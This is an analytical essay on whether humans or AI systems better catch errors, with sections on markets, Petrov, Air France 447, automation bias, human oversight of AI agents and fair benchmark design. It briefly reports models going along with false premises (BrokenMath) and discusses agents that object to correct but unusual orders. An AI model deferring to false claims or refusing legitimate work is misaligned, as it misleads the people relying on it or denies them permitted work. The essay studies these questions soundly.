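Responsibility and the severity of crises don't give humans a principled advantage either. Although a person can be dismissed and a program can't usefully be punished, Danielsson and Uthemann themselves say that it is often unclear who was to blame for a crisis even after it is over. And if a mistake could cost trillions of dollars, that is a reason to be careful in choosing any decision-maker, human or machine.

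Daníelsson seems to agree that most of the human lead is empirical. In a March interview, PKU Financial Review's *Jon Danielsson* (2026), he says that today's AI only matches patterns, lacks human understanding and can't cope with wholly unprecedented events. But he adds that if AI surpasses humanity, as some researchers predict, "then of course it will be able to deal with all of these issues". He also says of unprecedented crises, "Current AI has no ability to do better than humans here." If that is right, people and machines are equally bad at foreseeing such crises.

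### Language models in simulated markets

Researchers have begun to test whether LLMs repeat the errors people make in markets. One such error is herding, in which traders ignore what they know and copy others.

In a simple example of herding, an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 100, and each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50. If the first trader gets a good hint, she buys, and the price rises to 70 because her purchase reveals the hint. If the second trader then gets a bad hint, the two hints cancel out, so the asset is worth 50 to him and he should sell at 70. If he buys because she did, he is herding. He loses money on average, and the price doesn't reflect his hint.

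In the Federal Reserve study *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) used LLMs to repeat an earlier experiment of this kind with financial professionals. The professionals made the rational choice about half the time, and the LLMs made it between about 60% and more than 95% of the time. The LLMs relied mainly on their private information and were less likely to follow the market, so Hansen and Lee suggest that AI trading advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

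That result depends on the instructions and the setting. In some versions of the game, copying others is the profitable choice because their trades may reveal important information. Hansen and Lee could get the models to herd in these cases by explicitly telling them to maximise profit. Such herding is rational for each trader but can make a market less stable. The models also showed some human biases, presumably learned from human text.

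In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2025) had LLMs trade in a type of market well known for producing bubbles among human traders. Traders can calculate the asset's value from its dividends, but people often bid the price far above that value before it crashes. The LLMs mostly kept the price close to the asset's value and produced only weak bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's.

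A market of LLMs can still have bubbles. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) gave LLM agents different strategies in a simulated stock market. The agents followed their instructions, and the market produced both bubbles and sensible prices. An agent told to buy whatever is rising will help inflate a bubble, however well it calculates.

On these tasks the machines avoided a human error more often than people did, so people have no general advantage in resisting the crowd. But the tasks only partly resemble 2008. In the herding game each trader's hint is independent of the others', so using one's own information is a good defence against a shared mistake. In 2008 nearly everyone's information came from the same three rating agencies. A bank that ignored the crowd and trusted its own analysis could still make the same mistake as the others if that analysis began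 with the agencies' ratings. Players in the games also know what the asset can be worth, whereas buyers of CDOs had to discover that the stated risks were false.

### What if every bank uses the same model?

The formula for two loans also applies to two banks. Suppose each bank's risk model has a 10% chance of missing a hidden danger. If the models fail independently, both miss it in 1% of cases. That rises to 5.5% if their failures have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if the banks use the same model with the same data. With ten banks, independent models would all miss the danger in one case in ten billion, compared with one in ten for copies of the same model.

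Daníelsson worries that AI will bring banks closer to this second situation. A few companies supply the leading AI models, and a few others supply most of the financial data. A good risk-management system is expensive to build but cheap to share, so banks have a reason to rent one from the same supplier, and their regulators may end up using it too. He thinks people stabilise markets better than AI does, because people differ more from one another. The narrow range of strategies that Henning and colleagues found is some evidence for this.

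If he is right, humans have an advantage as a group even if none of them is wiser than a machine. That advantage is still empirical, because banks can use models with different designs and data, and regulators could require them to. Models trained on much the same text may share faults that nobody has noticed, but people don't always think differently when it matters either. The Commission wrote of the bankers who ran down their capital before 2008 that "too many of them were thinking alike".

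Variety also doesn't prevent every kind of crash. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, working paper 2024, journal article 2025) describes the choice facing a bank or its AI when prices suddenly fall. If the shock looks mild, the bank does better to hold on or even buy, which steadies the market. If the shock looks severe, it does better to sell before others do, because the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. Ten quite different models could all correctly conclude that they should sell, and do so at the same moment. People do the same in a bank run, but more slowly. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours.

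If the selling in a crisis were over in an hour, nobody would have time to consult law, history and ethics, which would weaken the best argument for human judgement in 2008. Officials then had a weekend to decide what to do about Lehman Brothers and a few weeks to work out what they wanted from the rescue. Daníelsson therefore suggests that central banks commit in advance to lending that starts automatically when the market meets set conditions. The authorities would have to choose their goals before the crisis, and he admits that traders could exploit a badly designed rule.

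## Do people catch the errors of the machines they supervise?

If central banks set up lending that starts automatically, officials will still have to watch it in case it goes wrong. In most plans for human control, a machine likewise does the work while a person supervises it and steps in when it makes a mistake. These plans depend on the person noticing the mistake in time.

### Petrov and the five missiles

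Supporters of human supervision often cite Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel who was in command of a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computers rated the alert's reliability as "highest". According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, his orders were to go by the computer readouts and report any attack. Instead, he rang army headquarters and reported a malfunction, and he knew he had been right when 23 minutes passed without an explosion.

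*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) suggests that clouds caused the alarm. A Soviet satellite was watching the American missile fields for infrared light from rocket exhaust. Around the autumn equinox, the sun, the fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight straight into the sensors.

Petrov knew nothing about the clouds, but he had other reasons for doubt:

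- His superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, and nobody starts a war with five missiles.
- Radar operators told him that they could see no missiles.
- The satellite system was new. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) explains that he worked on its software and that it had gone into service before it was fully ready.
- The alert was suspiciously clear. It had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he wasn't sure that a real one could have done so.

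Programmers could have written all of these into the system. Comparing the satellite data with the radar data takes a few lines of code. The point about five missiles is a probability calculation. Suppose an attack and a fault seem equally likely before anyone counts the missiles, and that so few would appear in one attack in 20 and in half of all faults. Seeing five missiles then makes a fault ten times as likely as an attack.

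Soviet engineers later did something of this kind. They rewrote the software to filter out reflections, and they apparently added a satellite in a different orbit, so that the system always saw the missile fields from two angles. But they made these changes after the false alarm. On the night itself, the program could apply only the checks its designers had thought of, while Petrov could use anything he knew, including American strategy and the system's history. This was a real advantage over a fixed program. A language model has also read about American strategy, and whether it would use that knowledge as well as Petrov did is an empirical question. (His own case would be a poor test, because the story is in the training data.)

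His reasons were also weaker than they sound. According to Forden and colleagues, the satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning and the ground radars about 15. So the radars would have shown nothing for about the first 15 minutes of a real attack, and Petrov seems to have decided in less than five. He later put the odds at 50-50. He also believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have raised the alarm. If he was right about them, the case is evidence about Petrov more than about people in general.

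War probably wouldn't have followed even if he had confirmed the attack. Several higher levels of command would still have assessed the alarm, and the Soviets planned to launch only after nuclear weapons had exploded on their territory.

American officers had handled a false alarm less well three years earlier. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the incident. A faulty 47-cent chip put the digit 2 at random into messages that NORAD, the North American air-defence headquarters, sent to other command centres. On 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started their engines. The centres also received data directly from satellites and radars, which showed no attack, and NORAD confirmed several times that there was none. The officers came to believe the numbers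 were false but still escalated the alert to a conference meant for real threats, and they took 32 minutes to end it. Three days later the false numbers came back, and the crews started their engines again.

These officers had noticed the error but kept following the procedure, perhaps because it had no step for what to do when nobody trusted the display.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France airliner was flying on autopilot over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. According to *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, the computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed. They disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode in which they no longer protected the aircraft against a stall.

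A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the co-pilot at the controls raised it. In less than a minute the aircraft was outside the range of conditions in which it could fly safely. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and didn't recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the fault began, killing all 228 people on board.

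The fault was minor, and the speed displays were wrong for at most about a minute. The computers had detected a problem in their data, but the crew never understood what had happened.

However, the designers had made the situation hard to understand. No message clearly stated that the measured speeds disagreed. At very low measured speeds, the computers also treated the measurements of the wing's angle as invalid, which silenced the stall warning. The blog Macroresilience points out that when the pilot briefly pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again, and he probably concluded that he had made a mistake.

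The co-pilots had also never practised flying by hand or following the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Partly for this reason, relatives of the victims blamed the companies more than the crew.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, had explained why such accidents happen. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets whatever is left, including the rare, difficult cases that nobody planned for.

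To deal with those cases, the operator may have to take over by hand. That skill fades without practice, and the more reliable the automation is, the less practice she gets. She also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge observed that operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but in an emergency there isn't time for that.

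Until something fails, the operator's job is to watch. But even a motivated person can't closely monitor a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails or when nobody is responding to it.

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital's system sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Staff had installed new software incorrectly. According to the SEC, the firm lost more than $460 million. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* reports that the system had sent employees 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened. The firm had not designed the emails as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

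Recent research supports Bainbridge's point about practice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI to find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those who had the assistant averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding bugs.

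None of this shows that people are naturally bad at dealing with emergencies. They get only the cases that the automation couldn't handle, so their failure rate looks worse than it would if they did the whole job. They can also do very well, as they did when an engine exploded on a Qantas airliner in November 2010. The crew faced 54 warnings and error messages, worked through nearly 60 checklists and landed safely, though they were lucky to have two extra pilots in the cockpit.

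Airlines can also restore lost practice with simulators, and BEA recommended regular training in recovering from stalls at high altitude. A second machine would supervise without getting bored or losing its skills. But if its developers trained it on past faults, its training data would include few examples of the rare cases.

### How often do people catch the errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 by having students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students had a computer that alerted them to events that needed a response. When the computer missed an event, these students missed it too 41% of the time, while students without the computer missed 3% of the same events. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges showed was wrong, students took it about 65%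 of the time.

If such an aid missed one event in ten, and people responded whenever it prompted them, together they would miss 4.1% of events, more than people miss without an aid.

Experts can also miss a machine's errors. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right assessment about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

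*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI generally did better than people alone. But on average they did worse than the better of the two, people alone or AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by about 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by about 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule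 the machine.

If so, human checkers will lower average accuracy on more and more tasks as machines improve, unless they learn to intervene less. But a control-room operator who makes the daily schedule slightly worse may still be worth having if she prevents one national blackout, and experiments with a few dozen short tasks can't measure whether she would.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from before mid-2023. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4o in a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. Doctors whose AI advice contained no errors scored 84.9% on diagnosing written cases. The others got advice with deliberate errors in half the cases and scored 73.3%, although they were free to ignore the advice. GPT-4o is now old, but a newer model might be harder to check, because its rarer mistakes may be as well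 written as its correct answers.

People supervising agents often can't check every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to switch from approving each action to watching for trouble. That may be sensible, but Bainbridge thought people were bad at this kind of monitoring. The figures don't measure how many errors users missed.

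### A checker who makes different mistakes

A human checker can be useful even if she is worse than the machine, as long as she makes different mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults, and a fault gets through only if both miss it. Then 4% of faults get through if their misses are independent, and 12% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

| Second checker | Faults it misses | Correlation with the first | Faults both miss |
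|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the first | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| A similar machine | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| A person who misses half of all faults | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| An equally good but independent checker | 20% | 0 | 4% |

A person who misses half of all faults would therefore add more than a similar machine that misses only a fifth of them. She would also add false alarms. If the person and the machine each wrongly report 10% of sound cases, independently of each other, together they will wrongly report 19%.

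But people easily lose this independence. The students in the flight simulation missed few events when they watched the gauges themselves but many when they relied on the computer, so their misses came to coincide with the computer's. One remedy is for the person to decide before seeing the machine's answer. Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each scan separately for the same reason.

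A second machine can also make different mistakes, if engineers build it differently. Flight 447 lost all three of its sources of airspeed information because they all relied on pitot probes. An aircraft could check its airspeed against the angle of its wings to the air, which it measures with another kind of sensor. After the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The second Soviet satellite helped because it had a different viewing angle.

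It is harder to make software differ in its errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers or teams write the same program independently, and tested the versions on a million cases. The programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, since some cases are hard for everybody. Large language models have a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had made them. A model is unlikely to notice a mistake in another model's work if it would have made the same one.

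In the bird experiment, people and machines together did much better than either could alone, which suggests that they sometimes make usefully different mistakes. That is a good reason to keep human checkers for now. But a human checker should be judged the same way as a second machine, by how often they miss the faults that the first machine misses. People and machines find some of the same cases hard, and language models have learned many of their errors from human writing. A second machine would be the better checker if its errors overlapped less with the first machine's than a person's do.

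### Can a machine learn practical judgement?

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, July 2026) gives a reason to think that no second machine could replace a human supervisor. It discusses systems, mainly military ones, whose outputs neither users nor developers can trace back to the inputs. Wood and Rebera hold that people can understand and respond to situations in ways machines can't, because this ability is "uncodifiable", meaning that nobody can reduce it to rules. They accept that a machine doesn't get tired or distracted, and that it may sometimes be the right overseer.

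One of Wood and Rebera's examples is a soldier who finds an enemy bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The enemy is a legitimate target, but the soldier may hesitate to shoot. A targeting system could identify the target correctly and miss what makes the soldier hesitate, since developers can't train it on everything that might matter. Wood and Rebera compare a good operator to an experienced animal handler, who can tell from small signs what the animal is about to do. They think operators can get to know an AI system in the same way, even if they can't see how it works.

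They are probably right that people can't write down all of what a good operator knows. Their claim that machines therefore can't have such judgement is weaker. They reason that if the ability could be codified, somebody could put it into the machine, and probably would have. But developers don't need to write a skill down to put it into a machine. Neural networks learned to recognise faces from examples, though nobody can state rules for recognising a friend's face in a crowd.

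"Codifiable" can mean here that a person could state the rules, or that some program could produce the same judgements, whether or not anybody understands how. Wood and Rebera give good reasons for denying that practical judgement is codifiable in the first sense, but to show that machines can't have it, they would need to deny that it is codifiable in the second. Their own description of opaque systems shows how much the two senses differ, because such a system works out part of its program from data, and nobody can say what that part does.

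Their account of how people acquire judgement widens the gap. Following Aristotle, they say that people become virtuous by practising the right responses until these become habits, not by learning rules. Training a network on examples, with corrections, also produces responses without stated rules. They could answer that a good person's habits include feelings, such as shame at a disgraceful act, and that machines have none. This may matter a great deal to whether a machine can be virtuous, but they would still have to show that a machine without shame makes worse decisions when supervising a power grid.

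Their point about training on every factor applies to people too, since no soldier has trained for every situation. Soldiers generalise from what they know, and how well machines do this is an empirical question. One useful test would be whether a machine stops for something important that nobody told it to look for. A language model can probably discuss the bathing soldier if asked, because philosophers have written about the case for decades, but that doesn't show it would raise the matter unprompted during a long task.

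Wood and Rebera also treat human judgement as a resource that runs out with fatigue and stress, and say that a nap is sometimes the right military decision. They want superiors to stop people with poor judgement from using opaque systems. They advise commanders to use such a system only when they would otherwise run out of judgement for later decisions. This limit would also give commanders more of the practice that Bainbridge said automation takes away. On their account, the human advantage depends on training, rest and character, and therefore on how well particular people perform.

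### Reasons that don't depend on better judgement

People may have good reasons, such as responsibility, to stay in charge even if machines judge better. Wood and Rebera argue that a machine can take over the tasks in a person's job but not the responsibility, which then has to pass to somebody else.

A Paris appeal court took this view of Flight 447 in May 2026, when it convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court found them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, and the judge said they had failed to grasp how serious the fault was. Both companies, which a lower court had acquitted in 2023, deny criminal liability and said they would appeal. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) quotes a father who lost his son and wants to see the executives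 of the time in prison, a punishment that nobody could impose on an autopilot.

An operator can also be wrongly held responsible for a system she barely controls. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that is meant to crumple in a crash. Petrov believed that the investigators tried to blame him for the false alarm to avoid admitting that the system had flaws. An operator can fairly take responsibility for a machine only if she has the time, information and authority to stop it.

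Another reason is that the people who have to live with a decision have a claim to make it. When a grid is short of power, somebody has to choose which districts to cut off first, and the residents may reasonably want that to be an official they can question and vote out. Their claim, like the legitimacy of ministers in a financial crisis, doesn't depend on who would choose better. Having to live with the result may also make people more careful, but it doesn't make them more capable. The crew of Flight 447 had their own lives at stake and still didn't recognise the stall.

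Neither reason is evidence of whether people or machines are better at noticing errors. A patient has the right to refuse an operation because it is her body, even if her surgeon is a far better judge of the risks.

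## What would show that machines match people?

Comparing how well people and machines notice errors is hard because somebody has to know which cases contain an error, and in a working control room nobody does. Researchers avoid this problem by building tests with known answers, but a badly built test can make either side look better than it is.

### Six conditions for a fair test

Suppose a grid company wants to know whether an LLM-based agent notices faults in its winter plans as well as an experienced operator does. It gives both of them the same plans and compares the results. For the comparison to be fair:

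- Some of the faults must lie in an assumption or a goal. A plan can add up perfectly and still leave out the solar panels, or meet its target by cutting off the same three villages every time.
- Nothing may hint that there is a fault. The company could ask for a staffing rota based on the plan and wait to see who objects to the plan itself. The Claude models in Lindsey's experiments noticed planted ideas far less often when nobody had warned them to expect any.
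- The plans must be new to both. If the agent's training data included a plan and the report on what went wrong with it, the agent may simply remember the answer.
- Both must have the same documents, tools and time, or the company must say how these differed.
- The company must measure how well people do on these plans instead of assuming that they would do well. It must also say whether they worked alone or in a team.
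- It must count false alarms, so some of the plans must have nothing wrong with them.

### Why false alarms matter

Suppose 100 of 10,000 plans are faulty and two checkers review all of them. Checker A catches more of the faulty plans but also objects to 30% of the sound ones, while Checker B objects to only 2% of the sound ones.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans caught, out of 100 | 80 | 60 |
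| Sound plans wrongly reported, out of 9,900 | 2,970 | 198 |
| Total alarms | 3,050 | 258 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 3% | about 23% |

A test that counted only the faults caught would rank A first. But an engineer who followed up A's alarms would find nothing wrong 97 times out of 100, and might soon stop checking them. A catches 20 more faults but raises 2,792 more alarms, or about 140 for each extra fault. Those alarms are worth checking if a missed fault would black out a city, but not if it would only misprint a bill.

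Planting too many faults hides this problem. If half of the 10,000 plans were faulty, A would catch 4,000 of them and wrongly flag 1,500 sound ones, so 73% of its alarms would be right. Researchers who plant faults in half their cases should therefore report a checker's results on faulty and sound cases separately. A company can then work out what share of alarms would be right at its own, much lower rate of faults.

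### Finding errors in other people's work

Scientific journals ask reviewers to find faults in papers before publication, which makes reviewers a good group to measure. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, then sent them to the reviewers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on the failings of peer review, a journal had accepted the papers before the researchers added the errors.

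On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Even if their misses were independent, three reviewers who each found 29% of the errors would together find no more than about 64%. They most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors related to a study's context. Such errors seem closer to a grid operator's wrong assumptions than statistical slips do.

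Training made little difference. According to a summary of the same trial by the non-profit ASAPbio, trained reviewers found more major errors at first, but the benefit had gone six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection.

Reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors. More than 60% of them reported the biased assignment of patients, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. They may have read more carefully, or objected to more things in general. The researchers could have told these explanations apart by sending some reviewers the original papers and counting how often they objected to sound work.

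*Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts* counted false alarms as well as errors found. After a one-semester writing course, English students were better at finding surface errors and much less likely to mark sound passages as wrong, but they were no better at finding faults in the text as a whole. A test made up mostly of surface errors would have missed this weakness.

Guijin Son and colleagues (2025) tested language models on similar work in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. They collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one, though some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had reported before.

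o3's 21% and the reviewers' 29% come from different tests, so they don't show that people were better. The BMJ reviewers were looking for errors that researchers had planted, whereas o3 was tested on errors in published papers, which had already got past the papers' authors and were probably harder to see. To compare the two, somebody would have to give them the same papers.

Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev's *BrokenMath* (2025) comes closer to testing whether a model questions what it has been told. It took problems from recent mathematics competitions, made their statements false, and asked models to prove them. The best model, GPT-5, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Good mathematicians might well do better, but this is a guess without their results on the same problems. GPT-5 and o3 are also more than a year old.

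Newer models have found errors that people missed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, a web browser whose code is public. This is impressive, but we can't tell from the count how many false reports the model made, or how many flaws a team of experts would have found with the same time and money. The model was also looking specifically for security flaws, so it had a hint that a fair test would leave out.

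### Games without instructions

A manager facing something new may have to work out the rules, and even what would count as success. Someone reviewing a paper or checking a proof already knows what standards to apply. ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games released in March 2026, tests whether a player can work out both the rules and the goal.

In the games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do, how the objects behave and how to win. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing games and the others in the set. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

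To get a human baseline, the Foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to try the games. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level. When the Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If *h* is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished a level, a machine that finishes it in *a* actions scores

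(*h*/*a*)²,

with a limit on the extra credit for beating the baseline. A machine that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, so a score of 100% is better than the average tester would have achieved.

In March the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Foundation's explanation was that AI systems could reason well only about subjects their training had covered, while human reasoning had no such limit. The gap closed within six months, though this explanation had made it sound like a principled advantage. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, which connects every company's models to the games in the same way. With another harness, the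 Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9%.

The two harnesses differ in what the model retains. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already shown how much these two settings matter in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With both on, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

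TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from different harnesses. Many reports had compared the two scores, and TNW acknowledges that it did too. Using the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning set to "none".

The standard harness treats all models alike, which makes it fairer for comparing them with each other. The adapter may be fairer for comparing a model with people, because a person playing the game remembers what she was thinking two moves ago, even if she didn't write it down. With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI, even in games that AI could solve. People still cost less. The testers earned about $13 for each game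 they attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game.

People and machines may also solve the games in different ways. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026) had people think aloud as they played. It found qualitative descriptions in 50% of 144 successful human games, compared with 14.3% of 119 successful games by three LLM-based systems. A qualitative description might be that a block slides until it hits something, without working out the coordinates. Astra's notes, by contrast, resemble algebra and record exact positions and lengths. People and machines may therefore make different mistakes and be useful checks on each other.

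ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar material and has a measured human baseline, but it doesn't meet all six conditions. The standard prompt describes the task as a game that the model should try to win, which reveals that there is a goal to find. The testers had at most 30 minutes for each game, a limit set for people. False alarms don't count separately, although a player who acts on a wrong guess wastes actions.

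More importantly, the games always reward reaching the goal, so a player who decided that a game wasn't worth winning would score zero. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that a machine can discover unfamiliar rules and an unstated goal, but not that it can tell when a goal is bad. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

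### Can we trust the scores?

Landgrebe and Smith think that high benchmark scores are weak evidence of general intelligence. One of their reasons is contamination, which happens because developers train models on much of the web, often including the test questions and answers. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming, it found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Other researchers hid wrong options from a multiple-choice test, and some commercial models could guess what they were, which is hard to do without having seen the test.

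They also point to faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench problems that a strong model had often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. This is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that they were too high, because some of the tests rejected correct solutions, which would have lowered them.

Their third reason is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, which is known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. For example, some companies privately tested many versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best result.

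The ARC Prize Foundation tries to prevent contamination by keeping most of its games private. But it suspects that developers' training closely covered its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour code for those puzzles although nobody had given it the code. A developer could also train a model on thousands of games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. The model would learn to play such games but might be no better at handling an unfamiliar kind of power failure. To rule this out, somebody would have to test Astra on unfamiliar problems of quite different kinds.

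Landgrebe and Smith admit that flawed benchmarks don't prove their case, but they describe a test that they think would support it. Examiners would use data from non-ergodic processes, keep it out of training, renew it continually and make the test hard to optimise for. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes).

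Read literally, this claim is false, since language models cope with most of the long sentences people type, and almost none of those sentences are in the training material. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean that machines can't cope with situations of a new kind, but they would have to say how new. An AI has won one of the forecasting contests, which come fairly close to the test they describe because the questions are always new and many depend on markets and politics.

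They don't say they would change their minds if a machine passed. They are confident that no test can detect lasting reliability without becoming a target itself. So a failure would support their view, but they could attribute a pass to a compromised test.

### Can we test for disobedience?

Deutsch sees something paradoxical in testing whether a machine can disobey. He imagines disobedience as a compulsory school subject, with an exam at the end of term and extra credit for pupils who don't turn up. If a machine objects to its instructions because the examiners reward objections, it is still doing what they want.

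But disobedience is useful to a grid company only when the objection is correct. The company can measure correct objections by hiding bad instructions in ordinary work. It should also include instructions that look strange but are right, such as an order to cut power to a hospital that has already moved its patients out, so that an agent that refuses anything unusual would raise false alarms.

Developers would train their agents for such a test as soon as they knew about it, so the company would have to keep inventing new faults. But a sound objection would still have value if it came from training. The operator also learned to object partly because teachers and colleagues praised her when she was right. If she can now find faults that none of them had thought of, it doesn't matter to the company how she learned.

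It is also hard to test the claim that machines can never question their goals. Deutsch writes that, without running a truly thinking program, nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think. If a machine raises no objections to its goals during a month of tests, that may be enough evidence to decide whether to use it, but it doesn't prove that the machine could never object.

### Changing the conditions

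A person can be committed to a goal without always achieving it. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, the philosopher Fleig-Goldstein (2026) therefore suggests testing how a system responds when its circumstances change. He calls a system resource-rational if it uses the best strategy available given its limits, such as memory or speed. Meta-reflection is the capacity to stay resource-rational when those limits change.

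For example, a rule for choosing chess moves may be best for a program that can look five moves ahead but poor for one that can look fifty ahead. If an engineer gives the program more computing power and it keeps the old rule, it lacks meta-reflection, at least for that change. The examiner can also take something away and see whether the system breaks down or switches to the best method still available.

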